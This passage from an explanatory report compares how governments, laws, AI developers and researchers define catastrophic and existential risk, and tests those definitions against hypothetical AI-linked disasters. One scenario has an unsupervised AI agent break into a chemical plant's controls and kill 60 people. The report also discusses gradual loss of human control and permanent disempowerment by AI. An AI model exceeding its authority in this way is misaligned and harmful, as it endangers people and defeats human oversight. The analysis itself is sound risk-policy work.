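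The UK register treats a failure of Britain's national electricity grid as catastrophic, even though other countries would still have power. On the MIT scale, the collapse of one country's infrastructure is only "severe", and the damage must extend across a continent to be catastrophic.

British officials score risks on environmental damage as well as on effects on people, essential services, the economy and security. Pollution can therefore raise a risk's rating even if it kills nobody. But officials combine the scores, so it would probably be hard for a risk to reach the top level through damage to nature alone.

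The 2023 register treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that develops over time, rather than as an "acute" emergency with its own impact rating. The government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, which also covers AI. Classifying AI as chronic makes sense because it can affect many other risks, but it means the register does not rate AI as a whole. An AI-assisted cyberattack could still be rated under cyberattacks.

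### Why the definitions remain unsettled

Sundaram and Mani reviewed research on global catastrophic and existential risk for UNDRR and the International Science Council. They conclude that neither term has a settled or universally adopted definition, and that inconsistent terms can impede coordinated governance and response. They do find a "common-sense understanding" of the scale involved, which may be enough for researchers, but governments need a more exact definition to decide when to act.

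Their review and the UNDRR briefing define global catastrophe differently, even though Sundaram and Mani also helped write the briefing, and UNDRR and the council commissioned the review to inform it. The briefing's definition depends partly on whether the catastrophe exceeds the world's collective capability. The review's working definition has no capacity test and refers instead to the possible loss of at least 10% of humanity or a change in humanity's future course. Sundaram and Mani also report a stricter proposal by Kemp and co-authors, which requires the loss of at least 25% of the population, about 2 billion people today, and severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

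Differences like these can make estimates of risk look contradictory. Sundaram and Mani contrast the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes this century with Cassidy and Mani's estimate of 1 in 6. Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, while Cassidy and Mani were estimating the chance of a very large eruption. Civilisation might survive most such eruptions, so both estimates could be right.

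Baum and Handoh define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system, which is in effect a test of the whole world's capacity to cope. Sundaram and Mani prefer this definition to a fixed death toll and call it "more meaningful", although they note that it does not address long-term effects.

The people who write these definitions come mostly from a few countries. Researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed to 64.8% of the publications that Sundaram and Mani counted, compared with 1.1% for researchers in Africa. This imbalance matters for a capacity test because the same hazard can affect rich and poor countries very differently.

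### A small flood and a large one

Suppose faulty AI software opens the gates of a dam in each of two imaginary countries:

| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40 | 900 |
| Other serious injuries | None | None |
| Damage | $300 million | $15 billion |
| Annual economic output | $3 billion | $3 trillion |
| Damage as a share of output | 10% | 0.5% |
| Can the country cope alone? | No | Yes |

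A strict capacity test would rank the first flood higher, although the second killed more than 20 times as many people. California's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would rank the second higher, because only that flood exceeds them.

The capacity test is more useful for deciding where to send help than for comparing losses. The poor country may need foreign doctors and tents, while the rich one can supply its own. But a regulator who relied on the test could give too little attention to an AI system that did enormous damage in a well-prepared country.

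But wealth does not guarantee capacity. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,200 people and overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in the United States. Stauffer and colleagues attribute this partly to poor preparation and communication. Whether an event exceeds capacity also depends on which community the assessor considers. The second flood might exceed the capacity of the town below the dam but not that of the country, and the OECD's phrase "a community or a society" does not specify which one counts.

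A worldwide test avoids comparing one country's resources with another's, but it assumes that countries will share what they have. If famine killed 100 million people in 30 poor countries while the rest of the world had enough spare grain to feed them, the disaster would have been within humanity's collective capability to handle. A strict version of the test would therefore exclude it, even though the death toll would be ten times that in Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a global catastrophe.

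## Four events tested against every definition

A count of casualties and a capacity test can rank the same two floods in opposite orders. Four more imaginary events show how widely the definitions disagree:

- **Explosion:** an unsupervised AI agent breaks into the controls of a chemical plant. The blast kills 60 people and destroys $2 billion of property in one country.
- **Pandemic:** someone releases a virus that a frontier model helped them design. It overwhelms hospitals on every continent and kills 15 million people, about two-thirds of COVID-19's excess deaths, before the world recovers.
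- **Ecosystem collapse:** a plant disease that a frontier model helped someone design kills most of one continent's forests and grasslands. Few people die at first, and investigators never learn whether anyone released it on purpose.
- **Slow build-up:** thousands of firms that build or use AI add a little more carbon dioxide, waste and water use each year, with no single incident.

AI plays a part in all four events, so none falls outside a definition merely for lack of a link to AI. Where a definition describes a risk, the table treats the event as a realistic prospect.

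| Definition | Explosion | Pandemic | Ecosystem collapse | Slow build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Excluded: far too small | Included: over 10 million deaths | Unclear: depends on financial loss | Unclear: no period for adding up losses |
| A tenth of humanity | Excluded: 60 deaths | Excluded: about 0.2% of humanity | Unclear: depends on later famine | Unclear: depends on later deaths |
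| Existential risk (Bostrom) | Excluded: no lasting loss of potential | Excluded: the world recovers | Unclear: "permanent" loss of potential? | Unclear: "permanent" loss of potential? |
| US Act, global catastrophic risk | Excluded: not "at the global scale" | Included: "severe global pandemics" | Unclear: "set back human civilization" | Unclear: "events or incidents" |
| MIT grid, catastrophic level | Excluded: under 1 million deaths and $100 billion | Included: over 1 million deaths | Included: "continental-scale devastation" | Unclear: no units for adding up damage |
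| Planetary boundaries | Excluded: no control variable | Excluded: no control variable | Included: forest area and extinctions | Included: total pressure |
| WHO pandemic emergency | Excluded: not a communicable disease | Included: meets all four conditions | Excluded: not a human disease | Excluded: not a disease |
| Johns Hopkins biological risk | Excluded: no biological agent | Unclear: beyond the world's control? | Unclear: beyond the world's control? | Excluded: not "sudden" |
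| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Unclear: effect on the Union market | Included: public health | Unclear: effect on the Union market | Unclear: "specific" to capabilities? |
| California, New York and Illinois | Included: more than 50 people | Included: help with a biological weapon | Unclear: was the disease a weapon? | Excluded: no "single incident" |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Excluded: not thousands of casualties | Included: well over thousands | Unclear: depends on economic damage | Excluded: not a model capability |
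| Anthropic, catastrophic risk | Excluded: "global systems" survive | Included: comparable to COVID-19 | Unclear: "global systems" | Unclear: "fundamental destabilization" |
| OECD, AI disaster | Included: disrupts "a community" | Included: disrupts societies | Included: disrupts societies | Unclear: "a series of events"? |
| UN complex global shock | Excluded: one country | Included: most countries | Unclear: enough countries? | Unclear: is it a shock? |
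| UK register, catastrophic level | Excluded: under 1,000 deaths | Included: over 1,000 British deaths likely | Unclear: depends on effects in Britain | Excluded: chronic, not acute |

Eleven of the 15 definitions include the pandemic, but only two clearly include the explosion. The ecosystem collapse is the hardest to classify, with eleven "unclear" results. Only planetary boundaries clearly cover the slow build-up, but breaching a boundary signals rising danger and is not in itself a catastrophe.

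The three American states share a row because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois definition is virtually identical to the other two. Under all three laws, the result for the ecosystem collapse depends on whether the disease was a weapon, which could depend on one person's intentions.

### Four tests behind the definitions

The deciding words in the table mostly come down to four tests, and several definitions combine two or more of them.

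| Test | Question | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How much harm is there? | The two academic death thresholds, the MIT grid, the state laws, OpenAI, the UK register |
| Geographical reach | How far does the harm extend? | The US Act, WHO, the UN, Anthropic, parts of the MIT grid, the EU's market requirement |
| Capacity to cope | Can the people affected manage? | WHO, Johns Hopkins, the OECD |
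| Irreversibility | Can anyone undo the loss? | Existential risk |

Planetary boundaries measure the magnitude of the pressure on nature, not the resulting harm. OpenAI's criteria and the EU's Code of Practice also include irreversibility as a secondary consideration.

Magnitude is the easiest test to apply, but the result can depend on which number is chosen. Under the earlier Californian threshold of more than 100 casualties, the explosion would have qualified only because it caused $2 billion of damage.

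A total can also leave out recovery. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large sell order and automated trading erased almost $1 trillion of market value from American shares, but prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control over AI, because traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms. The temporary loss was almost ten times the MIT grid's threshold for a catastrophe. It would not count in California or New York, because California's law and the bill text from the New York State Senate both exclude falls in share value.

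A magnitude test is even harder to apply to slow harm, because someone has to decide what to add up and over what period. Chin traces six AI risks from hazard to event to harm. For environmental risk, the hazard is energy-intensive data centres, and "there is no single event that triggers the harm". Chin compares this with chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. No single refrigerator caused an incident worth reporting, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals because of their combined effect, without waiting for a disaster.

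Geographical reach keeps the explosion out of the global category, but it doesn't measure severity. If a faulty update made every phone in the world restart, the effect would be global but trivial. Reach also depends on what the assessor maps. Chin uses the word for whether harm falls on people outside the activity that caused it, and labels environmental harm "externalized" but biological attacks "internalized". The "internalized" label is hard to accept for the pandemic, since almost all of its 15 million victims would have had nothing to do with the virus or the model.

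Capacity to cope works best as a test when there is a clear moment of need, such as when a hospital has more patients than beds. The slow build-up has no such moment. Suppose firms drain an aquifer for 20 years and a drought then leaves the region without water. Under a capacity test, the drought would count as the disaster, although the pumping had removed the reserve people needed to survive it.

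### How a local event becomes global

The place where an event starts may not be where it does most harm. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, combine research on worst-case disasters with research on how trouble spreads through connected systems. They describe global catastrophic risk in terms of four things:

- A **hazard** is an event or process that could cause harm.
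- A **vulnerability** is a feature of a system that makes the harm larger.
- **Amplification** is the process that turns the direct damage into something much bigger.
- **Latent risk** lies dormant now but becomes active if conditions change.

The container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, costing billions of dollars in lost trade. The ship was the hazard, and the dependence of so much trade on one canal was the vulnerability.

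The explosion could spread in a similar way. Suppose the chemical plant made 60% of the world's supply of an ingredient in common antibiotics:

1. The blast stops production at the plant.
2. Other manufacturers closed years ago because they were more expensive, so nobody can replace the supply quickly.
3. Governments ban exports to protect their own patients, and hospitals start to hoard, which makes the shortage worse elsewhere.
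4. A bacterial epidemic that doctors could normally treat begins during the shortage and kills 300,000 people in 40 countries.

The blast itself still killed only 60 people, but the event might now meet the US Act's test of harm at the global scale. It would certainly meet the UK's threshold if enough of the later deaths were in Britain. The death toll would remain far below 10 million, and on the MIT grid it would be "severe" rather than catastrophic. The event's classification would therefore depend on whether a regulator made it on the first day or a year later.

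The export bans in this example have real parallels. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that when food prices jump, trade restrictions usually raise them further. Each government may be acting sensibly for its own citizens while making the global problem worse.

They identify three trends that make such spread more likely: closer connections between countries, less diversity in what people rely on, and greater dependence on complex technology. For instance, the number of air passengers rose from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, giving a new disease more ways to spread. Food production increasingly depends on a few staple grains and a few large companies.

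These trends also have benefits. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade can protect a country from one bad harvest while exposing it to a failure that affects every supplier.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that spare equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can all stop a failure from spreading. They also warn against counting safeguards without checking what each one needs to work. Three backup systems offer little protection if they all use the same communications network. A country can also keep its engineers, medicines and generators but lose the ability to get them where they are needed.

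This research is better at explaining how a local disaster grows than at defining when it becomes global. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of 10% of humanity only as a loose guide to scale. They concede that their framework is not a complete causal model and can be poorly suited to slow hazards. When classifying a disaster with this framework, an assessor should look at what depends on the damaged system as well as the number of people hurt at the site. In the antibiotics example, governments could have identified the dependence on one plant before the explosion.

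### Permanence needs its own evidence

A pandemic that kills 15 million people is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity can recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds of permanent loss: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over their future.

They argue that deaths alone cannot measure the severity of an existential catastrophe. A large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of a disaster that killed an extraordinary number of people might still be able to rebuild. A death threshold would rank the second case as far worse, even though only the first involves a permanent loss of human potential.

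Permanence therefore needs separate evidence. Someone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why scattered populations with different ways of life would all die. Someone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why survivors could never regain enough knowledge and organisation to rebuild. A society that has not recovered after 50 years has had a long collapse, but not necessarily a permanent one. An estimate that recovery is unlikely doesn't prove permanence either, because it describes uncertainty about the future.

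Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that survivors of a global collapse might struggle to industrialise again because people have already used most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. Small, isolated groups might also shrink until they could no longer cooperate effectively, and then die out, even if the Earth remained habitable. However, survivors could scavenge metals from ruined cities, which would be easier than mining them. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that all reasoning about a world after collapse is speculative.

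Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference between catastrophe and permanent loss in a formula, which in simpler notation is:

Total existential risk = *C* × (1 − *Q*) + *G*

*C* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. *Q* is the chance that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes. *G* is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment.

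Suppose *C* is 5%, *Q* is 98% and *G* is 0.3%. The catastrophe then contributes 0.1 percentage points to a total existential risk of 0.4%. The other three-quarters comes from futures with no such catastrophe, which a survey of mass-casualty events would not cover. These figures are only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own.

The formula also shows why *Q* can fall even when existential risk falls. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, of which 100 contain a catastrophe and 10 of those end in permanent loss. *Q*, the chance of recovery, is 90%. A new safety measure prevents 70 of the recoverable catastrophes and 4 of the permanent ones. Of the 26 that remain, 6 are permanent, so *Q* falls to 77%. If *G* is zero, existential risk also falls, from 1% to 0.6%. A government that looked only at *Q* would wrongly conclude that the measure had made things worse.

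Irreversibility can classify events only if the test specifies what must be lost forever, because every death is irreversible, and so is the extinction of a single beetle species. For existential risk, the loss is humanity's future potential, but the ecosystem collapse might permanently destroy thousands of species while leaving that potential largely intact. A government that waited for proof of permanent loss would also be too late to prevent it, so the test is more useful for setting research priorities than for triggering legal powers.

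### One common scale or separate thresholds

A common scale would make documents about AI easier to compare. "Catastrophic" can mean 51 serious injuries in a Californian safety report, a million deaths on the MIT grid or the destabilisation of global systems in Anthropic's policy. A reader comparing them could easily mistake different definitions for different levels of danger.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois show some convergence. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, and the Illinois General Assembly's text uses the same thresholds. Morrison Foerster suggests that New York's alignment with California could make compliance easier for developers operating in several states. A company can use one assessment of catastrophic risk for all three laws, although other duties may differ.

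California's law also encourages some convergence with federal and international rules. Under the text in AGORA's archive, the Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards when it recommends changes to the definitions of covered models and developers. The state may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

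The case against one threshold is that governments make different decisions with it, and mistakes in those decisions have different costs. Suppose a model might cause $10 billion of harm. If an incident report costs $50,000 and one report in 100 leads officials to prevent the harm, reporting is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 2,000. If suspending the model costs $500 million but always prevents the harm, the chance must exceed 1 in 20. The same danger can therefore justify a report long before it justifies a suspension. (The calculation ignores effects that are hard to price, such as lost public trust or harm to people who depend on the model.)

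Existing laws use several thresholds. California's threshold for incident reports is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both California and New York require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which is shorter than their usual reporting deadlines. For disasters in general, the U.S. Code sets a lower threshold for emergency planning than for assessing global catastrophic risk.

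| Purpose | Suitable threshold | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A single death, or a dangerous failure that injured nobody | Critical safety incidents in California |
| Prevention | A capability, or a growing total, that could lead to mass harm | Developers' capability thresholds; planetary boundaries |
| Emergency powers | Severe harm that is imminent or already spreading beyond control | The proposed FRONTIER Act; WHO's pandemic emergency |

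Separate thresholds also have drawbacks. Companies have more rules to follow, and officials can waste time arguing over which one applies while an incident is growing. A company might also describe an event in whatever way avoids the strictest duty. These problems are a good reason to have few thresholds and give them different names, but a weaker reason to use the same number to trigger both an incident report and an emergency shutdown.

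Shared measurements would have many of the benefits of a common scale without forcing every law to use the same threshold. Governments could record deaths, serious injuries, financial losses, the number of countries affected, the share of people without essential care and the time services take to recover. They could record environmental damage in the units used for planetary boundaries, such as hectares of forest or tonnes of nitrogen. A legislature could then set a threshold for each legal power without deciding how many hectares of forest equal a million deaths.

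This would help with the explosion, the pandemic and the ecosystem collapse, because each has a recognisable beginning that could prompt someone to start measuring. An incident-reporting system would never produce figures for the slow build-up, however low its threshold. Governments would have to collect those figures from firms every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and set a limit on the total.
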